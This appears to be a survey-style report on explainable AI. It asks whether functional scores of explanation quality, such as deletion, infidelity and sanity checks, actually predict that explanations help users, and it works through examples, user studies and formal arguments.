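# Do higher explanation-quality scores mean that explanations help users?

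## The assumption and the terms needed to test it

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Most XAI methods give post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure works out why an already trained model gave a certain answer. The procedure only approximates the model, so its explanation can misrepresent it, and researchers need a way to tell better explanations from worse ones. They usually compute a functional score, which measures explanation quality without human participants. They commonly assume that explanations with better scores also help users more.

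Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, took a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "goldfish" and compared several heatmaps of that prediction, coloured overlays showing how much each pixel mattered. One came from RISE, their new method, which repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records the classifier's confidence each time. Another came from LIME, an older method that works with patches of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. To rank the heatmaps, they blanked out pixels from most to least important according to each heatmap and tracked the classifier's probability for "goldfish". A faster drop gives a better score, and the RISE heatmap scored best. This doesn't show whether the RISE heatmap would help someone who works with the classifier more than the LIME heatmap would, because the score can be calculated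 without anyone looking at either one.

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately excluded people from their evaluation of heatmaps, arguing that this reflects the classifier's own basis for a decision more fairly and saves time and money. For example, a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. If heatmaps were scored against a box that a person drew around the car, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the road would lose points. This is a good argument about how to find out what drives a classifier, but it doesn't address what a reader gets out of the heatmap.

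Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, observe that researchers routinely report higher explanation-quality scores as evidence of better explanations and implicitly assume that users benefit. The abstract of *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. The paper presents a new kind of heatmap organised around concepts such as "yellow beak". Its evaluation lists human interpretability as a separate item, yet the abstract moves directly from leading results on computed benchmarks to progress toward "truly interpretable" explanations.

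Heatmaps like these are feature attributions, which give each part of the input, such as a pixel, word or table column, a number for its importance. A counterfactual explanation instead presents a changed input for which the model would have answered differently. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if their income were slightly higher. Scores for both kinds measure properties of the explanation. Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for, and compactness is how small it is, such as how few features it names. Correctness gets much of the attention, on the reasoning that even a short explanation may mislead people if it misrepresents the model.

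### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way of sorting evaluations into three types. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For a diagnostic system, doctors make diagnoses with it, and an important baseline is how well they would do with explanations written by other humans. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can stand in for experts, who are scarce and expensive. Participants might pick the better of two explanations or predict what the model will do. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of quality instead of people, as the goldfish score does.

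Doshi-Velez and Kim say that functionally grounded evaluation is most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the regulariser, for instance in human-grounded experiments. (A regulariser is a term in the training objective that pushes a model toward some property, such as using few features.) Both of their examples of proper use include this condition in brackets. In one, showing that a method gives sparser results than its rivals is a fine contribution, assuming that someone has run experiments showing that this kind of sparsity is desirable.

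They also allowed functional evaluation for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Nearly any new method qualifies for the first exception, but it is harder to apply to scoring methods, because there has been time to validate them. Petsiuk and colleagues scored heatmaps by removing pixels in 2018, and in 2026 Elisha and colleagues still rely on perturbation tests, which measure how the output changes when the input is altered, as evidence of faithfulness.

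In 2017, nobody had established in any general way which proxies suit which real applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as their first open problem and sketched a way to approach it using a large table, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well the method worked on the task. With enough cells filled in, standard statistical tools could identify the factors that make a method suit a task. They acknowledged that filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

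### Two links

The assumption that explanations with higher quality scores help users more combines two claims, either of which can fail without the other. The first, the measurement link, is that the score tracks the property its designers had in mind, such as correctness. The second, the benefit link, is that explanations with more of that property help users more.

In the goldfish case, the measurement link holds if a fast collapse in probability means that the heatmap found the pixels the classifier used. It may not, because altering pixels makes pictures unlike ordinary photographs, and Petsiuk and colleagues warned that this can fool a classifier. For example, if an oval patch is uncovered on a blank canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. Baer and colleagues add that no metric measures correctness directly. Some metrics perturb the input and others compare the explanation with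 a known location of the relevant features, and the two approaches can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

The benefit link holds if a person with the more correct heatmap can do something that a person with the less correct one cannot. Baer and colleagues divide the question in nearly the same way. They call this part largely untested, whereas many papers address whether explanations reflect the model.

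The difference matters when interpreting results. If people do no better with high-scoring explanations than with low-scoring ones, the high-scoring explanations may not have been more correct, or they may have been more correct without that helping anyone. The comparison alone cannot show which. Constructing explanations with a known degree of correctness removes the measurement link, so an experimenter can test the benefit link by itself.

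In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) take an engineering perspective and similarly separate the algorithm that generates explanations from the interface that presents them. They argue that the algorithm needs mostly computational checks and the interface needs user studies. They also note that a correct explanation can still be useless for a given task. But they suggest that counterfactual methods would need only checks on correctness and other measurable requirements of the domain, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with humans.

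This applies Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, which seems to justify less than one would expect. Evidence that counterfactuals help people is about a type of explanation. It doesn't show whether, of two counterfactuals for the same refused loan, the one with the better score helps the applicant more, which anyone choosing between methods by their scores needs to know.

### What counts as a benefit

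Researchers who do test explanations with people measure different things. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 papers with user studies by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability (which includes satisfaction), and how well human and AI perform together. In this report, user benefit means only a measured gain in what people can do, so a favourable rating does not count.

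The main test of understanding is forward simulation, in which participants see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model will output, even when the model is mistaken, and the experimenter withholds that output during the test. Often there is a training phase first, in which participants learn after each guess what the model did. Researchers take accuracy above chance as a sign of understanding. This inference is weakest on familiar material, because anyone who can recognise a goldfish can guess what a good classifier will call it, with or without a heatmap. Prediction is also only one of the abilities that go with understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a variant, counterfactual simulation, in which participants work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

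To measure decision quality, researchers show a person the AI's advice, usually with an explanation, let the person make the final decision, and record how accurate or how fast the decisions are. Someone can get better at predicting a model without making better decisions, for instance because the task was already easy.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers still define it in different ways. Some studies ask for a decision before showing the advice, so they can also take into account whether the person was right at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four cases. If the person was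 right at first and the AI is wrong, keeping the decision is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person was wrong at first and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the decision is incorrect self-reliance.

A person can make more correct decisions than someone else while being worse at telling the AI's correct advice from its wrong advice. Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right in 75 of 100 cases. A person who always follows it gets 75 right without distinguishing good advice from bad. Another person follows 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and overrules 14 of the 25 wrong ones. This person gets 74 right but shows some ability to spot errors. The total number of correct decisions doesn't show this difference, so it helps to report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they overrule wrong advice. *When Modalities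 (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both rates for an experiment in which the version of the interface changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told its errors from its correct advice.

Trust and satisfaction are attitudes, and researchers mostly measure them with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis insist on separating trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, because people may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it without ever assessing its advice.

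Placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no relevant information, show most clearly why good ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helps users. The idea goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts. A researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said that she had to make copies, which gave them no reason to let her go first.

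Eiband and colleagues applied this to a mock nutrition app, which asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". They recommended that future studies include a placebo group alongside the usual group without explanations, because researchers can't otherwise attribute an effect to what the explanation contains. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) write in *Beyond Satisfaction* that few studies have done so. Their own participants found placebo and informative explanations equally satisfying but scored better on a test after the informative ones.

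### How often researchers check

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 XAI papers. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that pointed to an evaluation with people. The team checked these by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study of some kind in 128, or 0.7% of all the XAI papers. The other 109 included papers whose authors held that a method explainable by design needs no human experiment, and papers that only compared a method's output with human labels.

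The 0.7% is very likely too low. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had "human", "user" or a close variant just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "User study" and "participants" do not match, so the search would miss the abstract of Baer and colleagues, who tested 200 people. It would also miss any paper that reports its experiment only in the main text, and it left out workshop papers and everything not in English. The denominator of 18,254 also includes some papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues think broad testing with people is probably unnecessary.

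They reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Other counts suggest that the error could be larger. Suh and colleagues cite Nauta and colleagues' earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five reported an evaluation with users. Rong and colleagues, whose search terms did include "user study" and "participant", found their 97 papers in nine publication venues over five years. It seems very unlikely that all of Scopus holds only 128 for a decade. Neither survey can be used to correct the percentage, because they cover different sets of papers and Rong and colleagues did not require that a study test a new method. Testing with people is a minority practice on any of these counts, though perhaps not as rare as the title states.

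The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen do not report how many people took part, and some rely on two or three experts. Many amount to asking participants whether they find the method explainable or prefer it to a clearly worse alternative.

Few such studies would test the benefit link, even if they were done well. A test has to compare explanations that differ in the property, or at least in the score, and measure what people can do with them. A paper in which users approve of one new method counts among the 128 but does not test the link.

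## What the scores calculate and how far they agree

A test of whether higher-scoring explanations help users more has to vary some property of the explanations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reduced the many possible properties to twelve in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, the survey of 300 papers mentioned above. They call these the Co-12 properties because each name begins with "Co".

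| Concerns | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How accurately the explanation reflects the model |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it accounts for |
| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | How well it sets this output apart from other possible outputs |
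| | Covariate complexity | How hard its features and their interactions are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | How large it is |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | How well it fits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | How well it agrees with what people already know or believe |
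| | Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

Correctness and completeness are easy to confuse. A heatmap that marks a single pixel may be correct, if that pixel mattered, but it leaves out nearly everything else. Marking the whole image leaves nothing out but probably gives most pixels the wrong importance.

Of the 312 papers in the survey that introduced an explanation method, 58% evaluated it quantitatively, and most of those measured only one or two of the properties in the table. When a paper measured only one, it was often coherence, which concerns people's expectations rather than the model.

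The number of scores has grown since. For *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature up to about January 2025 and found 362 publications that introduce or use functional scores. They merged more than 360 individual metrics into 41 groups and sorted them under parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. None of these obviously matches context, the Co-12 property closest to what a user needs. *EXCODER* (2026), which presents a method for classifying time series, still takes its evaluation from the older scheme.

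### Deletion and insertion

Deletion is the score from the goldfish example. The evaluator replaces features, from most to least important, with a neutral value called the baseline, such as black for a pixel, until only baseline values remain. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output, so smaller is better. Insertion starts from an input of only baseline values and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

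For example, a model might calculate f = 3a + 2b + c and ignore a fourth input, d. All inputs are 1, so the output starts at 6. The baseline is 0.

| Inputs removed | Output, order a, b, c, d | Output, order b, a, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the outputs by 6 and giving each of the four steps a width of one quarter normalises the area. Joining the points with straight lines gives ¼ × (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.08 + 0) ≈ 0.29 for the first order and ¼ × (0.83 + 0.42 + 0.08 + 0) ≈ 0.33 for the second. The correct order gets the better score, as it should. The insertion areas are 0.71 and 0.67. In a model that only adds up its inputs, the insertion area is always one minus the deletion area, so calculating both adds no information.

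When inputs interact, removing one may not reveal its importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that answers yes if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one doesn't change the answer, so whichever is removed first looks useless.

There are several variants of deletion. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a benchmark for attribution methods, use the average drop in output when the most relevant features go first:

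MoRF = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x_k)], summed over k = 0 to L

Here x_k is the input with its top k features masked, and a higher MoRF is better. LeRF is the same average when the least relevant features are masked first, and ABPC is the average gap between the two output curves. In the worked example, the correct order has a MoRF of 4.0 and an ABPC of 2.0, and the order that starts with b has a MoRF of 3.8 and an ABPC of 1.6.

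All of these scores depend on the fill value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed when they replaced the deleted pixels with something different. They also prove that this happens in linear models like the one above. If deletion sets inputs to zero, the methods that score best are those that rank inputs by weight times value. If it adds random noise instead, the methods that score best rank inputs by weight alone. For example, if a were 0.5 instead of 1, setting a to zero would lower the output by 1.5 and setting b to zero would lower it by 2, so b should be deleted first. But noise of a given size would still change the output more when added to a than to b, so under that fill a should be deleted first. The two fill values therefore correspond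 to different ideas of what it means for an input to matter.

Insertion rankings changed much less with the fill value, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from early images that are still far from anything the classifier normally handles. They think the score mostly rewards methods that get the image out of this state quickly. None of the existing fill values they tried both removed the information and kept the image natural. Retraining the model on inputs with the features removed would avoid strange images, but, as Nauta and colleagues point out, the evaluator would then no longer be testing explanations of the original model.

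### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four inputs get the same score as 6, 4, 2 and 0, although the second set doubles every effect. Infidelity takes the numbers into account. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, it is

INFD = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

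Here, I is a random change to the input. The term φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds the results to give the predicted drop in output. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower score is better.

In the worked example, suppose the perturbation I switches off one of the four inputs at random. Attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 predict every drop exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The doubled attributions are off by 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their infidelity, the average squared error, is 3.5. Attributions of 2, 3, 1 and 0, which swap a and b, are off by 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their infidelity is 0.5.

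So the swapped attributions score better on infidelity, but the doubled ones score better on deletion (0.29 against 0.33). Both scores are called faithfulness, yet they disagree even on a sum of three terms. It isn't obvious which should count for more, because the doubled set is better for finding the most important input, while the swapped set is better for estimating how far the output will fall without b.

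### Completeness and compactness

To measure completeness as coverage, researchers test whether the features that an explanation names are enough to account for the output. A preservation check keeps only those features and looks for the same decision. A deletion check removes them all at once and looks for a different one. Shanklin and colleagues give graded versions for a set of named features R, where s is the model's score for its original answer:

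sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where higher is better

In the worked example, an explanation that names only a covers 3/6 of the output. Naming a and b covers 5/6, and naming all three features covers everything. The three explanations are equally correct in what they include, but they become less compact as they become more complete. We can use the scores to describe this trade-off, but not to decide how much coverage an extra feature must add to be worth a reader's attention.

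Researchers also sometimes train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate a complex one and report how often the two give the same answer. Nauta and colleagues call this fidelity and count it as a measure of completeness. They stress that it does not measure correctness, because the simple model may reach the same answers in a different way. The measure often causes confusion because "fidelity" can also mean correctness, so a score's name does not reliably show what it measures.

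"Completeness" is also the name of a mathematical axiom that requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Integrated gradients, a method that satisfies the axiom, moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates that this method recovers the full difference even when the output has levelled off, so that the sensitivity at the input is close to zero.

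In the worked example, attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 add up to 6, as the axiom requires. Attributions of 0, 0, 0 and 6 also add up to 6, but they credit the whole output to the input that the model ignores. The axiom also doesn't guarantee that the explanation a reader sees covers the whole output. If an app calculates all four attributions correctly but displays only the largest, the reader sees an explanation of half the output.

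Compactness is the simplest property to calculate. If an explanation names k of d features, its size is k and its sparsity is 1 − k/d, so naming only a gives 0.75 and naming a and b gives 0.5. In a heatmap, nearly every pixel has some value, so researchers often measure how concentrated the values are. One formula is the entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of feature i in the total attribution, ignoring signs. It is 0 when one feature has everything and highest when all features have equal shares. Attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give 1.01, out of a possible 1.39. The Gini index, familiar from statistics on income inequality, works in a similar way but rises with concentration. None of these formulas contains the model. An explanation that named only the unused input d would be perfectly compact.

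### Overlap with a known region

Other scores compare a heatmap with a region marked in advance. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the region, and the score is hits / (hits + misses) over many images. Intersection over union keeps only the heatmap pixels above some threshold, then divides the area they share with the region by the total area the two cover. If the region has 10,000 pixels, 8,000 heatmap pixels are above the threshold, and 6,000 pixels are in both, the score is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues use no threshold and calculate the share of all attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside the region.

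The meaning of such a score depends on where the region comes from. If a person drew a box around the object, the score measures agreement with people, which Nauta and colleagues classify as coherence. The model may have used something else, like the classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on multiple-choice reading comprehension and then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer as before for 64% of the items. A person marking the important words would surely include the question, but for many of these items a correct explanation should give it little weight.

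Ju and colleagues don't completely dismiss agreement with human labels. Most attribution methods never see those labels, so a match may well come from the model. But it may also come from the picture alone, as the edge detector discussed below shows.

To score agreement with the model, an evaluator has to know what the model uses. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels to bird photographs at random and altered the photographs, for instance with a watermark, so that only the alteration could predict the label. A classifier with near-perfect accuracy must then rely on the altered region. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently put nearly all of its attribution there. The best was SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features. When the altered regions made up 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution in them on average, compared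 with 40% for a random heatmap.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *AttributionLab* that a model can be perfectly accurate while using only part of what the designers planted. One of their models relied on objects at the edge of the image and ignored those in the centre. This is a problem for any score that penalises a heatmap for missing part of the region, but less so for the share of attribution inside the region, since whatever the model uses should still be in there. They therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours, which means they know exactly which pixels are relevant. However, a hand-built network may be a poor guide to trained ones, and they offer the result only as a check that can expose bad methods.

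### Sanity checks for heatmaps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known checks of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either case can't be explaining what the model learned.

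Plain gradients and GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers, passed. Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed when the weights became random. These heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients fell in between. With random weights, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible. A viewer could easily mistake such a heatmap for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing.

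A pass shows only that a heatmap depends on the model in some way, not that it is correct. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues turned the first check into a score and applied it to heatmaps of pure noise, which ranked well because they were different every time.

### How differently the scores rank methods

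In a larger comparison, Stassin and colleagues applied 14 scores to nine real heatmap methods and three dummies (the noise, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the middle of the image). They used the older image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They compared pairs of scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both scores rank the methods in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

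Two measures of compactness, one based on entropy and one on the Gini index, agreed almost perfectly, with a tau between 0.94 and 1.0. Among the correctness scores, no pair was significantly correlated across all the classifiers and datasets. This is weak evidence that the scores disagree, because only twelve methods were ranked, and one pair reached correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet classifiers. The rankings of the three dummy methods are stronger evidence against the correctness scores. None of the scores consistently put all three dummies near the bottom, and on ResNet-50 two versions of deletion gave the noise a good rank.

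The M4 benchmark contains a similar result. Li and colleagues report these scores for ResNet-50, where SmoothGrad is a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image:

| Heatmap | MoRF (higher is better) | ABPC (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
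| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |

Each of the three real methods comes first on one score. GradCAM is the best of them on ABPC and the worst on the other two. On MoRF it scores only slightly better than the random heatmap, presumably because deleting scattered pixels ruins a photograph even if they were unimportant. ABPC largely cancels this effect, because reversing a random deletion order makes no difference. That seems a good reason to prefer ABPC to MoRF.

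Across all the models and methods, the correlation between MoRF and ABPC was only 0.29, and between MoRF and infidelity it was close to zero. ABPC and infidelity agreed moderately, with a correlation of −0.44 (the sign is negative because lower infidelity is better). Li and colleagues then put all their scores on a common scale and averaged them to get one ranking. That ranking depends on which scores are included in the average.

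A researcher can also choose a score that makes a particular method win. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods for text and made each one score best by changing how the evaluation altered the sentences. The method that calculates importance by deleting words won when the evaluation deleted words, and the method that uses likely alternatives won when the evaluation replaced words with likely alternatives. The third method lost all four of these comparisons, then won when the researchers designed an alteration that resembled its own procedure. Deletion-type scores therefore partly measure how similar a method is to the test. Researchers may choose such a test in good faith, because people who invent a method will naturally find a test built on the same idea convincing.

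Some disagreement is measurement error. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested heatmap scores with methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire is reliable. They found that the scores can be inconsistent from one image to the next, and that papers calculate scores with the same name in different ways. More recently, in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their own experiments that existing evaluations still don't compare heatmaps fairly or meaningfully.

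The disagreement also extends beyond pictures. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits up a neural network's internal activity. It compares attributions for single inputs with attributions for the model as a whole, and checks both against the measured effects of intervening on the features. Attributions for single inputs were better at predicting the direction of an effect, but not at ranking effects by importance once the analysis controlled for how active the features were. The better method again depends on the criterion, though this finding is tentative because most of the associations between attributions and measured effects were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

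### Why correctness scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from the idea of faithfulness. "Accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves several things unspecified, and each score defines these differently. They break a score into its comparisons (the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model), its assessment (what counts as a good response to each alteration) and its aggregation (how the results combine into one number). Infidelity compares the input with randomly altered versions, assesses the squared error of the predicted change, and takes the average. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with the named features removed, and counts a large drop as good.

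Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness provably can disagree about which of two explanations of the same output is better. For example, suppose a model detects complaints by adding 0.6 to its score if a message contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "refund". A message with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation names only "awful" and another names only "refund". "Awful" ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces 0.6 by itself, while "refund" produces 0.3. "Refund" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score by 0.3, while removing "awful" changes nothing as long as "dreadful" is still there. Both rankings are accurate, because sufficiency measures what would be enough for the output and comprehensiveness measures what the output depends on.

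On this view, an evaluator should choose a score by considering what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons for the refusal. They reconstruct the evaluation implicit in a procedure that a US bank proposed for selecting those reasons. The legal setting supports some of that evaluation's choices but leaves others open, even though the notice has an unusually well-defined purpose.

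This account seems right about cases like "awful" and "refund", but it doesn't justify every disagreement between scores. It is hard to think of a purpose that would make black the right colour for deleted pixels and white the wrong one. Yet Stassin and colleagues found that changing the fill value could lower agreement between two rankings by the same deletion score to below 0.2. With a version that deletes whole patches, agreement was above 0.85 for every pair of fill values, so better measurement can remove some of the disagreement. It can't settle the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and whether either predicts how well people perform is a separate empirical question.

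## Why a higher score might or might not help a user

### The case for functional scores

There is good reason to expect explanations with better scores to help people more, because people can't reliably learn how a model works from an explanation that misdescribes it. Suppose a loan model decides on income alone, but the explanation names the applicant's postcode. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to treat neighbours alike. That prediction will often be right, because neighbours tend to have similar incomes, but it fails when their incomes differ.

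Compact explanations might help users because people have limited attention. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites earlier work in which people given longer explanations had more trouble predicting the output of a house-price model. It also cites a study in which the completeness of explanations mattered for forming an accurate picture of a recommendation system. Both findings are plausible, but they favour opposite changes to an explanation.

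Scores also have a practical advantage. Sokol and Vogt point out that user studies are expensive and hard to repeat with a changed set-up, whereas researchers can calculate another metric afterwards at little cost. A developer with thirty variants of a method can't recruit a few hundred people for each, but can score all thirty and discard the worst. Adebayo and colleagues' check with randomised weights, for example, needs no participants. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cautions that failing this check may reflect a particular combination of network, method and task, so a failure is a reason to reject the method for that use but not necessarily for every use.

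A score can screen out unhelpful explanations if low scores predict that an explanation won't help users, even if high scores predict nothing. Papers that use scores to pick the best of several reasonable methods need a much closer link between the score and how much an explanation helps.

### From the score to the benefit

A more correct explanation helps a person only if they notice what is different about it, interpret it properly, infer how the model works, and act on that knowledge, and they can fail at any of these steps.

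Baer and colleagues suggest that people may not notice differences in correctness, or that the differences may lie in parts of the explanation that nobody looks at. Chaszczewicz reports something similar with the randomised networks, where some metrics showed a clear change in heatmaps that looked much the same. She therefore doubts that even a "golden" metric would be enough, since users may simply look at the picture.

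People can also misread an entirely correct explanation. A small decision tree is its own explanation, so it describes the model exactly. Yet Sokol and Vogt cite research in which people took the question at the top of the tree for the most important one, though it may not be. Baer and colleagues laid heatmaps over line graphs and afterwards asked participants what pattern the AI had used. Of 200 people, 23 wrote only about the highlighting, not the line underneath. They may never have worked out what the highlighting was for.

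Even someone who reads a heatmap properly learns only which parts of the input the model used. In that experiment, the simulated AI based its answers on peaks and troughs in one stretch of the line, and participants had to discover this themselves. Of the 51 who saw fully correct heatmaps, 28 predicted fewer than 80% of the AI's answers correctly.

Finally, people may understand an explanation but have no use for it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Most contained almost no relevant information that the participants' own judgements lacked.

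The losses add up. If 80% of users got through each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, only 41% would benefit.

### What people need to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal argument that better decisions depend on what people already know about the task. They use these definitions:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
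|---|---|---|
| f | Task decision boundary | The true answer for each input |
| g | Model decision boundary | The model's answer for each input |
| z | Model error | 1 where f and g differ, otherwise 0 |
| f^H, g^H, z^H | Human approximations | What a person takes f, g and z to be |
| H | Task-specific intuitions | What the person knows or assumes about the task, rightly or wrongly |
| E | Explanation | Something calculated from g |

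Forward simulation measures how well g^H matches g, decision accuracy measures how well f^H matches f, and appropriate reliance depends on how well z^H matches z.

Chen and colleagues prove that if people can't see the model's answer, an explanation can improve their understanding of the model (g^H) even if they know nothing about the task. This supports the link between correctness and understanding of the model. But if people can see the answer, an explanation that comes only from the model can't improve their understanding of the task (f^H) or of the model's errors (z^H) unless they also have intuitions about the task (H). The proof assumes that the model's answer is the best guess anyone could extract from the model. The explanation then adds no information about the truth, so a person without intuitions can do no better than follow the model every time, and the two together can't outperform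 the model alone.

Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. A heatmap highlights "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled "sports". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with that label, and so get better at predicting the model's labels. But the alien can't tell whether the label is right, unlike a person who knows what basketball is. That person would also become suspicious if the heatmap highlighted "the".

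Any score that compares an explanation only with the model will be the same for both readers, so a developer can't use it to tell which audience the explanation will help. Chen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the model is not enough to improve people's understanding of the task or of the model's errors.

They then ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw an AI's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. They agreed with the AI 54% of the time when the features had their real names, and 71% of the time when the features were called A and B, which made intuition of little use.

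Seventy participants believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 91% of predictions when the explanation highlighted education, and with 84% of the same predictions when it highlighted age in a way that contradicted their beliefs. So the explanation's effect depended on participants' intuitions. However, the experiment measured agreement with a synthetic model, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't test their theorems directly. The result also suggests that an explanation that matches a mistaken belief could make people agree with a mistaken model.

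Guo and colleagues later considered the opposite extreme, an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the inputs relate to the truth. They prove that an explanation doesn't help this reasoner either. The explanation is a function of the input and the model's answer, so a reasoner who has both can already infer everything in it. Explanations can therefore improve decisions only for people between these extremes, who know something about the task but can't work out everything themselves. For example, a highlighted phrase may save a hurried reader from searching a long document. How much it helps depends on the reader's time and knowledge, which a correctness score doesn't take into account.

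### Faithful detail and intelligibility

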